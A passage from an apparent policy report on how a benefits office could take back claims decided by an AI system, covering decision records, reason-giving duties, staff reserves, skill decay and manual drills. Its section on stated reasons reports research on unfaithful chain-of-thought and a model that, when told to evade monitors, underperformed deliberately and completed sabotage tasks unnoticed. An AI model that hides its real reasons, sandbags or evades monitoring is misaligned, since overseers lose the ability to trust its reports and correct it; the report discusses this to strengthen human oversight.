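| What the caseworker sees | What the caseworker must redo |
|---|---|
| Countable income of $1,200, but payslips that average $1,343 | Look for the missing $430, read the rule on back pay and perhaps ask Ms R. for the employer's letter again. A caseworker who trusts the payslips will wrongly refuse her |
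| A request for a second bank statement | Read the first statement line by line to find the transfer, or assume the request was a mistake and drop it |
| A deadline of 27 June | Check whether the rules allow it. A caseworker who applies the usual deadline will refuse the claim a week early |

If a caseworker can finish a claim in 15 minutes with a full record but needs the usual 45 with a bare one, the 50 remaining caseworkers would take just under five weeks to clear the open claims with full records and just over fourteen weeks with bare ones. New claims would keep arriving in the meantime.

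The office also needs the file if a claimant appeals. According to the West Virginia Office of Inspector General, at a March 2026 hearing over a refusal of food aid, the state's exhibits included extracts from its manual, a case comment, notices to the claimant and a verification checklist, and four of its employees testified. If an AI system refused the claim, no employee can testify to having made the decision, so the office has to rely more on the file.

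### Duties to give reasons and keep records

American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave when it acted, and they don't accept reasons its lawyers supply later. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a dispute between the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and the managers of a utility company. The Supreme Court set aside the Commission's order because the stated grounds did not support it. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result on new grounds, which the Court accepted in 1947. In *State Farm* (1983) the Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not explained why it gave up on airbags. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, requires whoever decides after a hearing to state the reasons and the evidence.

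Caputo argues that duties like these let judges check experts whose conclusions they can't assess themselves. He also suggests that inspecting an AI model's reasoning could give people a more complete guarantee than they get from human agencies.

The right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a duty to give reasons, but it binds the EU's own institutions, so a national benefits office's duty comes mainly from national law. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must log events automatically (Article 12), and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months (Article 26). Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU's postponement also applies to these duties. A log could satisfy Article 12 by showing that the system opened Ms R.'s payslips at 10:14,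 without showing why the system left out the $430.

French law comes closer to describing a record a caseworker could use. An authority must tell people when it used an algorithm to reach a decision about them. If they ask, it must disclose how much the algorithm contributed, the data it used and their source, and the criteria and weights applied to their case. In 2018 the Constitutional Council added that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control. A language model has billions of parameters, and no single one represents a criterion such as back pay or childcare, so an office that lets the model decide alone would struggle to list how much weight each criterion received.

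Public-records law also requires the office to keep what it has written. The US Federal Records Act requires federal agencies to document their decisions adequately, and the Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the federal food-aid programme, requires states to keep the files and notes that affected the outcome of a quality-control case. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that digital systems do not automatically produce such records or store them in a form that can't be altered. The office therefore has to include both requirements in its specification before it buys a system.

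An office can also have a reason on file for every case and still be unable to defend its decisions. In 2025 staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, used ChatGPT to decide which humanities grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion without giving it their definition of the term, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that at least 1,400 recipients got materially identical termination notices within three days, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026). Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government, mainly because Congress had given DOGE no authority over the grants. She also wrote, in a passage quoted by the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, that ChatGPT may have inferred that the staff wanted grounds for termination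 and supplied "rationales" to match.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many AI models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through the problem before answering. Researchers call it faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. They usually test this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. They then count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint in cases where the hint changed the answer.

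In tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The exact figures depend on the method of classification, as three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their working texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. An office that keeps only the final answer therefore loses much of the explanation. Some suppliers give customers only a summary of the working text, so the office should ask for the full version in the contract.

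*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university-admission decisions, which are closer to benefit claims than a science quiz with a planted hint. The researchers changed one detail of an application at a time and checked whether the decision changed. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, though their finances were the same. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, it treated a debt ratio as disqualifying in the first and the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second.

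Stated reasons seem more reliable when the model has to work something out. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models some simple hints and some that required a calculation to use. All eleven followed simple hints, often without mentioning them, and GPT-5.5 did so most. With the harder hints, unmentioned use fell to about the level of chance for most models. The test can't show whether the models failed to decode the harder hints or were less willing to follow them once they had to reason. Still, it suggests that the office can trust the explanation of Ms R.'s average income more than the explanation of a quick judgement, such as whether her account of a missed appointment is believable.

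Newer models do not necessarily give better explanations of their decisions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI says these findings come largely from adversarial tests, that it found no hidden messages in the chain of thought, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. It concludes that auditors need other methods besides reading the chain of thought.

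A benefits office has no reason to tell its system to hide anything, so the adversarial results have little bearing on ordinary casework (deliberately false records are a separate problem). But an upgrade could improve the decisions while making the explanations less informative, so the office should check the records again whenever the supplier changes the model. On current evidence, Caputo's better guarantee is still some way off.

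### Deciding afresh from the file

A handback may not require the model's real reasons. The caseworker who takes over Ms R.'s claim has to make a decision that is right under the rules and be able to explain it, so what happened inside the model doesn't matter if the file contains the facts and the rules. The second *Chenery* ruling fits this view because it let the Commission decide again on new grounds. The office would likewise be making a new decision rather than finding a better justification for the old one.

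Food-aid programmes already have decisions checked by people new to the case. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart A*, quality-control reviewers may not have prior knowledge of the household or the decision under review. Massachusetts requires records detailed enough for such a reviewer to judge whether a decision was reasonable and accurate.

An AI system's files may not meet that standard. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six open-weight models apply written rules to cases and justify the results. On average, 40.2 per cent of the correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent grounds. The share ranged from 24.8 per cent for the best model to 76.7 per cent for the worst. In one example, two answers correctly reject a claim, one because of a missed deadline and the other because of a lack of coverage. The first overlooks a valid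 waiver. A caseworker who reads only that answer and then finds the waiver might grant a claim that the rules exclude. Automatic checks were little help, since the best of 17 scored 57.69 on a scale where guessing scores 50.

Refusals can also rest on several grounds at once. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family that applies for public housing but has too many assets and owns a home, either of which disqualifies it. The model mentioned only the assets, so the family could spend them down, reapply and be refused again. Arunkumar tested 20 models on such cases, under rules for food aid, public housing, student aid and computer access. The strongest models gave explanations that could lead to a different outcome in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several grounds, and the smallest in 23 to 70 per cent. The strongest models did worse when a refusal had four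 or more grounds. Asking the model to name every rule helped considerably, as did giving it the rules. Without them, one model dropped from 97 to 58 per cent, which is a good reason to store the rule version with each claim.

A caseworker who has all the facts can fill in a missing ground, but an AI system that refuses a family over its assets may never collect facts about its home. The caseworker then has to gather them from the beginning. Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision rules themselves. In the benefits office, the AI model would read documents and extract facts, and ordinary software would apply the rules and list every ground. This would also make the French disclosures easier, but a person or a model would still have to apply rules that require judgement, such as whether someone made a reasonable effort to find work.

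Deciding a case afresh is least effective against bias when the case is borderline. If a tenth of the office's claimants mentioned their religion and the effect on loans also applied to their claims, it would change about 3,700 decisions a year. A caseworker could defend many of these decisions individually, because reasonable people might decide a borderline claim either way. The office would find the pattern only by changing one detail in many stored claims and running them through the system again, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. For that it needs the original inputs and a working copy of the model.

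The AI system's explanation can also sway a person who is meant to judge the case afresh. In an experiment reported in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), the participants who saw the most explanatory information about an unfair model were the most likely to rate it fair and the least likely to notice the unfairness. Caseworkers should therefore make judgement calls before they read the system's reasons. For calculations, they can read the reasons first, because they can check the sums against the payslips.

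A model's explanation is worth checking even when it sounds specific, because it can still be wrong. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models why they had ruled out an option, and about 32 per cent of the specific complaints named a gap that the option's profile did not have. If each reason in the file links to a document, a caseworker can quickly spot that kind of mistake.

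### Storage, privacy and staff time

Storing these records costs little. If the system writes 10,000 words of reasoning per claim, a million claims a year produce about 60 gigabytes of text, which fits on a phone. Scanned documents, most of which the office has to keep anyway, add about 5 terabytes at 5 megabytes per claim.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a model's working text may include guesses about a claimant's health, relationships or honesty that no caseworker would write down. Claimants may have a right to see the text, and anyone who stole it would learn far more about them than their income. The office could keep the short reasons in the case file, store the full text separately where only auditors and appeal staff can read it, and delete the full text once the time for appeals has passed. Deleting it sooner would protect claimants better, but nobody could then investigate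 a fault discovered in the second year.

The AI system writes the reasons, so the main work for staff is checking that people can use them. Each year, caseworkers could decide 1,000 randomly chosen claims from the file without seeing the outcome. At 45 minutes each, this would take 750 hours, or half of one caseworker's time, and the sample would measure the share of unusable files to within about 3 percentage points. Stopping the AI system with bare records would take about 13,700 more staff hours than stopping it with full records, which equals 18 years of these checks. This comparison leaves out claimants who have to send their documents twice or who give up.

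## Keeping people who can still do the work

Good case files save caseworkers time, but the office still needs enough people to read them. If the AI system stopped tomorrow, the benefits office's 50 remaining caseworkers would need help from people in other jobs in the department or from outside it. The office has to know beforehand who would come, because recruiting and training new people takes months.

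### How many people the office needs

Suppose 30 per cent of claims, or 300,000 a year, can't wait, perhaps because the claimants have no other income. At 2,000 claims a year per caseworker, processing them takes 150 full-time posts. The remaining staff fill 50 of those posts, leaving 100 unfilled.

A list of 100 names would be too short. Some people won't come when the office calls, and those who do will be slower than a caseworker in daily practice. The office can allow for both:

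people needed = urgent full-speed posts still uncovered ÷ (relative speed × share who report).

If reservists work at 60 per cent of normal speed and 70 per cent of them report, each name on the list is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of a post. The office therefore needs 100 ÷ 0.42, or about 238 reservists. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Relative speed | If 50% report | If 70% report | If 90% report |
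|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | 357 | 278 |
| 60% | 333 | 238 | 185 |
| 80% | 250 | 179 | 139 |

The formula uses averages, so a list of exactly 238 gives the office only about an even chance that enough people report. A list of about 255 would raise the chance to 95 per cent if people decided independently. They may not, since a flu epidemic or the school holidays would keep many of them away in the same week. If only half of the 238 came, they would fill 71 posts, and the office could decide 24 per cent of claims instead of 30.

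The calculation also assumes that the 50 remaining caseworkers spend all their time deciding claims. Reservists will have questions, and if ten of the 50 spend their time answering them, the office is 110 posts short and needs 262 reservists.

The share of claims that can't wait matters even more. At 60 per cent, the office would be 250 posts short and would need 595 reservists, more people than it employed before it automated. Even at 30 per cent, about 173,000 claims would be waiting after 90 days with a reserve, compared with 222,000 without one. But with a reserve, the people waiting would be those harmed least by the delay.

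### How quickly unused skills fade

A relative speed of 60 per cent is a guess, but psychologists have studied how fast people lose skills they have stopped using. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. In a typical experiment, researchers trained people to a set standard, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice.

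After more than a year without practice, performance was about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations lower than just after training, though only three results covered a gap that long. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would now do worse than about nine in ten newly trained people. Mental skills faded more than physical ones, and accuracy faded about three times as much as speed.

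Both findings are a concern for casework, which is mental work that has to be accurate. The formula counts only speed, so a reservist could seem fast enough while getting many more claims wrong. If reservists filled 100 posts for 90 days with an error rate 5 percentage points above normal, they would make about 2,500 extra mistakes. The office should check their decisions in the first weeks, which would add to the experienced staff's work.

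The experiments probably overstate how much a former caseworker would forget. Laboratory studies supplied 88 per cent of the results, and their participants had learned a task briefly and then stopped, whereas a caseworker may have decided 2,000 claims a year for a decade. Earlier reviews ranked continuing to practise a task after first getting it right as one of the best protections against forgetting, but Arthur and colleagues had too little data to test this properly. Their figures are likely to be better at predicting how much outsiders would forget after a short course than how much former caseworkers would.

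A larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports and estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13. The skills studied had a physical component, so these figures don't apply directly to benefit claims. But if mental skills fade faster, as the older analysis suggests, reservists from outside need a refresher at least twice a year.

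### Skills that fade on the job

The 50 caseworkers who stay could also lose their skills if they spend their days approving an AI system's decisions. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date.

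*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

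Critics have raised several objections to the study. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. Budzyń and colleagues report that the centres performed almost twice as many diagnostic examinations in the second period, after Poland suspended its screening programme.

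In the same study, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent. Something other than the doctors' skill, such as the mix of patients, may therefore have changed between the two periods, which would weaken the study's main conclusion.

A Norwegian trial tested more directly whether using AI erodes doctors' skills, and found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI, 26.7 per cent while they used it and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment their results once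 they stopped using it were no different from before.

The trial is too small to rule out a fall of roughly 5 points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way apart from the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the problem has no established solution yet.

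In both countries, doctors kept examining patients themselves. A supervisor who approves an AI system's decisions has largely stopped doing the original work, so loss of skill is a bigger concern for the benefits office than for the hospitals, even if the Norwegian result is the right one.

### Accountants, call centres and new recruits

The nearest office example is a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade it used specialised software to track its fixed assets, such as equipment, and calculate how much value they lost each year. In 2015 it replaced the software with a general accounting system that left most of these calculations to people with spreadsheets. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed 16 people for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and found that the accountants had lost some of their expertise, had to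 relearn complex procedures and thought they were likely to make mistakes.

The software was not AI, and nobody had measured the accountants' skills before the company adopted it. Only two of the people in the first 13 interviews were directly involved in the fixed-assets work. Still, the case is close to a handback, because the company withdrew the automation and the staff had to manage without it. The loss had gone unnoticed while the software ran. A later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), describes how this can happen. As people rely more on a system, they become complacent, pay less attention to its output and stop keeping up their own skills, and they and their managers may not notice.

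*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a study of a call centre whose staff answered customers' messages with an AI assistant. When the assistant failed, they still worked faster than they had before they got it, perhaps because it had taught them better ways to handle a conversation. The staff had kept handling the conversations themselves, while the accountants had left the calculations to software. Two workplaces are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast suggests that an AI system that helps caseworkers decide damages their skills less than one that decides for them.

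Staff may lose some skills sooner than others. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), writers reported that they no longer kept up skills they considered low-value, such as proofreading and summarising, but still practised those they thought critical. Caseworkers might reasonably stop practising reading payslips and adding up income because these steps are dull. But they take up much of the time on an ordinary claim, and the office would most need people who could do them if the AI were stopped.

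New recruits are a separate problem, because they have no old skill to fall back on. In a trial by Anthropic researchers, 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, Scientific American reports. A caseworker who joins the office after automation should therefore learn to decide claims with the AI switched off. Good results with the AI on don't show whether this training worked. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial with almost 1,000 consultants in which those with generative AI did better on data-science tasks than those without it. That result measures what people can do while they have the tool.

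### Four ways to keep people

**A standing unit** decides a fixed share of claims by hand all year. The benefits office could put 150 caseworkers in the unit and give them 30 per cent of claims. If the AI system stopped, they would carry on working, and the only change the office would need to make is to send them urgent claims first. Schmitz and Bryson argue that an agency needs enough employees to absorb crises and turnover while keeping its institutional knowledge. A standing unit can do both, because new recruits learn from people who decide claims every day.

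The office should choose the unit's claims at random. If it sent only the difficult ones, the staff would lose their speed on the simple claims that make up most of the caseload. The unit must also work without the AI system's summaries and suggestions, or stopping the system would disrupt the unit as well. Some of the unit's claimants would wait longer than people whose claims the AI system decides, which is hard to defend unless the unit handles urgent cases first.

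**Rotation** gives people with other jobs regular spells of casework. They could include the AI system's supervisors, appeals officers and staff elsewhere in the department. The office needs these people because rotating only the 50 remaining caseworkers would keep them in practice without adding anyone. Since the extra people are already employees, perhaps 95 per cent would report for duty. If they work at 80 per cent of normal speed, the office needs about 132 of them to fill the 100 missing posts. If each spends a tenth of the year on claims, the scheme takes up the equivalent of about 13 full-time posts.

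Governments already move staff like this in emergencies, as Denmark did for debt collection. HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, runs a Surge and Rapid Response Team that helps departments that suddenly have too much work. In spring 2020 the Department for Work and Pensions moved thousands of staff from other duties to process Universal Credit claims. It also relaxed some checks to get people paid, and overpayments rose sharply. While rotated staff cover a stop, their other jobs go undone, so the office shouldn't rely on the people who pay the claims it approves.

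The doctors in the Polish study alternated between days with AI and days without, and their results without it still fell. If that finding is right, an afternoon a week of casework without AI might not be enough to maintain skills. Several weeks at a stretch would at least give people time to get back into the habit of checking things themselves.

**A paid reserve** consists of outsiders whom the office trains and pays to be available. The model is the military reserve, which Arthur and colleagues mention as a case where people may get formal training only once or twice a year and must then perform at short notice. The U.S. Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has a civilian version, with reservists whom it deploys to disasters. Since 2022 federal law has protected their regular jobs while they are away, which should improve turnout. A benefits office would want the same protection,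 because an employer has little reason to release someone for 90 days to decide claims.

FEMA's experience also shows that a reserve needs qualified people as well as enough of them. The Government Accountability Office found that in October 2017, after three major hurricanes, more than half of FEMA's deployed staff were working in roles for which they were not fully qualified by the agency's own standards. If the benefits office gave each of its 238 reservists one week of real claims every six months, they would work about 17,900 hours a year, equivalent to 12 full-time posts. They would decide around 14,000 claims, which would offset some of the cost of training. The full cost of a reserve is covered in the later cost comparison.

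**A call-back list** names former staff who have agreed to be contacted. It costs almost nothing, and the people on it know the job. The 450 caseworkers who left would be enough if 37 per cent returned and worked at 60 per cent of their old speed. But people retire, move away and find other work. If the list shrank by a tenth each year, 266 names would remain after five years, and 63 per cent of them would have to return. The benefit rules would also have changed several times since they left.

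The number of people who volunteer to return is a poor guide to how many will end up working. When the British health service appealed for former staff in 2020, tens of thousands came forward, but many never got a placement. The benefits office can avoid some of the delay in bringing people back by renewing security checks and preparing computer accounts in advance. An American agency would also normally have to deduct a retired federal employee's pension from their salary unless it obtained a waiver, and few retirees are likely to come back to a stressful office for the difference.

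| | People needed to fill 100 posts | Working time used in a normal year | Likely start after a stop | Time since last practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing unit | 100 | 100 posts | Same day | None |
| Rotation | 132 | 13 posts | Days | Weeks or months |
| Paid reserve | 238 | 12 posts, plus payments for being available | Days to weeks | Up to six months |
| Call-back list | 450, if 37% report | Almost none | Weeks to months | Years |

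The start times are estimates, and they depend mostly on preparation. A reservist with a working password and a current manual could start within days, while a former caseworker who needs a new background check might miss the first month.

The standing unit is the only model that depends little on assumptions about turnout or memory, but it uses by far the most staff time. A mixture of models would use less. The office could rotate its 50 remaining caseworkers between supervising the AI system and deciding claims by hand, add 66 rotating staff from elsewhere in the department and keep 119 paid reservists. The rotating staff would fill half of the missing posts in the first days, and the reservists would fill the other half soon afterwards. Former staff could then help with the backlog, where a few weeks' delay matters less.

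A call-back list of former staff is most useful in the first year or two after automation, when the office is also most likely to discover that the AI system doesn't work. It would be sensible to ask staff to sign up before they leave, and to replace the list with a trained reserve as it shrinks.

### The American duty to keep in-house capability

The closest precedent for a legal duty to keep such people concerns contractors. Policy Letter 11-01, published in the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), reserved some work for federal employees. It let contractors perform "critical functions", meaning other work that an agency needs to carry out its mission and stay in control of it, if the agency kept enough capability of its own.

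Agencies needed enough federal employees with the training and experience to understand the agency's needs, work out alternatives, manage the work and monitor the contractors. Officials had to judge case by case whether they had enough, taking into account, among other things, what would happen if a contractor defaulted. To answer that question honestly for an AI supplier, an official would have to think about fallback capacity.

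About 30,000 people signed a form letter on the proposal that complained of excessive outsourcing and asked for more work to be reserved for federal employees. About 240 signed another, which warned that the policy would discourage managers from using the private sector. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy replied that agencies could often keep using contractors and deal with overreliance by putting more resources into managing their contracts.

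This answer limits how much the letter would help with a handback, because an agency can manage a contract well without anyone who could do the contractor's work. The benefits office could fairly argue that it complied because it has 50 experienced supervisors who understand the claims, check the AI system and know the alternatives on the market, even though it would still be 100 caseworkers short. If the office ran the AI system itself on its own servers, there might be no contractor performing the function, and the duty might not apply.

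It is hard to tell how well agencies have kept the duty. Four years after the letter, the Department of Energy's *Policy Flash 2015-31* (2015) repeated the duty to the department's contracting staff and told them to familiarise themselves with it, but that doesn't show whether the department had enough people. The letter set no staffing number and left the judgement to each agency, so an outside auditor would have little to check a claim of compliance against.

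A version for AI could fix this by requiring the benefits office to state what share of claims people could decide without the AI system, how soon they could start, which people it was counting on, and what it assumed about their speed and turnout. An auditor could then phone a sample of the 238 reservists to ask whether they would come, and a drill would show how many claims they could decide.

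## Drills in running the function by hand

Until the benefits office calls in its 238 reservists, it can't know how many would come or whether they could still decide a claim. It can find out with a manual-operation drill, a planned exercise in which people do the work with the AI system switched off. Airlines, hospitals and electricity companies have had to prepare for losing automation, though mostly older kinds than AI.

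### From a desk exercise to a regional week

The office could begin with exercises that affect no claimants, fix the obvious faults and then move on to real claims:

| Exercise | What people do | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise, half a day | Managers talk through a stop, from the order to the first payment | Nobody knows who may give the order |
| Closed claims, one day | Caseworkers and reservists decide old claims without seeing the outcome | Slow work, mistakes, files with missing evidence |
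| Call-out, one evening | The office phones all 238 reservists and asks a tenth of them to log in the next morning | Dead phone numbers, expired passwords |
| Live claims, one day | One team decides real claims and sends real letters | Payment software that accepts decisions only from the AI system |
| Regional week | One region's team decides claims unaided for five working days | Recovery time, output and error rate |

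Suppose the region receives a tenth of the office's claims, about 1,900 a week. It gets a tenth of the emergency staff, which is 5 of the 50 caseworkers and 24 of the 238 reservists. If 70 per cent of the reservists come and work at 60 per cent of normal speed, the team is equivalent to about 15 full-speed caseworkers and can decide about 575 claims a week, 30 per cent of the total. The AI system decides the rest. The office should pick the team's claims at random from new applications and from those the AI system has already started, because a real stop would leave staff with both kinds.

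The office also has to set the pass mark beforehand. A mark of 575 claims would be too strict, because the team misses it whenever fewer than 17 reservists come. If reservists decide independently, that would happen in about 44 per cent of drills even if the 70 per cent assumption were right. With a mark of 500, the office would pass about 93 per cent of drills if the assumption about speed were also right.

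Two more marks cover errors and recovery time. The office could accept errors in up to 8 per cent of the team's claims, compared with the usual 5. It can find them with little extra work by running the AI system silently on the same claims, as it did before the launch with the roles reversed. Recovery time could run from the first phone call to a reservist until the first day the team decides 100 claims, with a limit of ten working days.

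A drill can also uncover work that nobody planned for. In a real stop, staff have to sort the claims to find the urgent ones, so that those can be decided first. At two minutes a claim, sorting a million claims a year takes about 33,000 hours, which is full-time work for 22 caseworkers. The office would need about 53 more reservists to cover it.

### Which other tools to switch off

In a drill, switching off the decision system isn't enough if the caseworkers' other tools also run on AI. The French government inspectorates IGAS, IGF and IGA argue in *AI and the public administration* (2026) that all public officials need secure general-purpose AI tools if the government wants to end "shadow AI", the use of unapproved tools. Brookes (2026) points out in *Two AI questions every government technology programme should ask its testers* that a new government platform may also arrive with AI features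 already switched on. A caseworker might therefore rely on AI, almost without noticing, to search the benefit rules, translate a claimant's letter, read the figures off a payslip or draft a reply.

The office chooses which of these tools to switch off based on the failure it is rehearsing. If a court has stopped the decision system, translation can probably stay on. If a supplier has withdrawn its models, the office has to switch off everything that runs on them, including tools other companies built. It needs a list of the model each tool uses, which it could draw up during the first desk exercise. It also needs substitutes, such as an indexed manual, letter templates and interpreters on call.

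The rules of the drill should forbid caseworkers to use chatbots on their own phones, which some may be tempted to do under pressure. Using one would make the office seem better at working by hand than it is, and could send claimants' details to a company with which the office has no contract.

### What pilots practise

Airline pilots also spend much of their working time supervising automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that they fly by hand more often in "low-workload conditions" (NBAA, 2013). The FAA's later circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, with different combinations of automated aids. Both documents are advisory, and in 2016 the FAA still could not easily tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. A benefits office should therefore log who practised, when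 and on how many claims.

NASA researchers tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, cites the study as showing that cognitive skills like these erode quickly without practice. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) reports that the airline association IATA surveyed 5,650 people, whose overall view was that pilots can lose manual skills if they don't practise regularly. The survey is weaker evidence than the simulator study because it records opinions.

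Casework is almost entirely cognitive. If reservists only add up income from documents the AI system has already chosen, the drill would leave out the skill they are most likely to have lost, which is noticing that a document is missing.

Practising manual flying in easy conditions is safer for passengers, but it also has limits, because automation often fails when the workload is high. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The speed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the crew were losing control. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

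### How hospitals cope without their records

Hospitals plan for downtime, when staff can't use the electronic patient records. According to *Contingency Planning*, an American federal guide, the substitute procedures depend heavily on clinicians' input and cooperation and need continuous review. The Texas Medical Association's *SAFER Guides Help Safeguard Practice Operations During EHR Downtime* lists recommendations that include keeping paper forms at hand and testing staff on the procedures. Vanderbilt University Medical Center wants the downtime policy available on paper in all clinical areas, and its advice on when to declare a downtime covers systems that are too slow for normal work. The benefits office needs a similar rule for declaring a downtime, since managers might otherwise wait for weeks while the AI system decides fewer and fewer claims.

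The guidance is more detailed than the evidence that it works. When a hardware fault shut down the records system at Boston Children's Hospital for several days, staff used paper charts and postponed several procedures, according to AAPC's *Electronic Health Records Advice to Help You Prepare for an EHR Shutdown*. A cyberattack can affect many hospitals at once, as in May 2017, when WannaCry led English hospitals to cancel at least 6,900 appointments. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally, so it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. A desk exercise is a cheap way to find that sort of fault.

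Ireland's health service needed more than four months to restore all its servers after criminals encrypted them in May 2021. Staff went back to pen and paper, and an independent review found that the service had not prepared for such a widespread failure. Hospitals kept treating patients because they had lost only their records and computers and still had their doctors and nurses. A benefits office that had delegated its work to AI would also be without most of the staff who used to do that work.

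The drill should also include the work that remains after the computers return. CRICO's *EHR Downtime*, guidance for American clinicians, warns that entering information from paper forms and reconciling it with other systems takes time. If the benefits office's case database also failed, and typing up each paper decision took ten minutes, 500 decisions would take about 83 hours.

### The Ukrainian power cut

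On 23 December 2015 hackers took control of computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened the breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The companies restored it within six hours by sending engineers to work the substations by hand, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

The crews were prepared partly by accident. E&E News reported that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls and that the crews knew where to go. Ordinary equipment failures had also given them a lot of practice at restoring power.

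The hackers had planned to hinder the response. They scheduled backup power supplies to shut down, wiped hard drives and ruined the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely. At one company they also jammed the call centre for three hours. More than two months later, engineers were still operating the substations by hand.

Manual operation may be a less reliable fallback than the quick recovery has led some people to believe. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, praised the Ukrainian operators but warned that companies more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. *The Ukrainian electric grid cyber attacks were not "success stories"*, a more critical article from Control Global, argues that the outage would probably have lasted months if the attackers had also closed the breakers again, which can damage equipment. *Attacks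 on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (Humphreys, 2024) reports that after another attack in 2016, operators had to close breakers by hand without a full view of the system, which put equipment at risk.

The benefits office has another reason not to expect a recovery in six hours. The 225,000 customers were spread across more than 50 substations, so engineers brought back power for up to 4,500 customers on average each time they restored one. A caseworker who decides a claim helps only one household, so the benefits office needs many people who can keep deciding claims for months, whereas the grid needed a few who could reach the right places.

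E&E News reported that Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefences "a step backward". That may be right for a power company, whose main worry is an attack, but better security would not help the benefits office if a court stopped its AI system for making unlawful decisions.

### Whether any government requires drills

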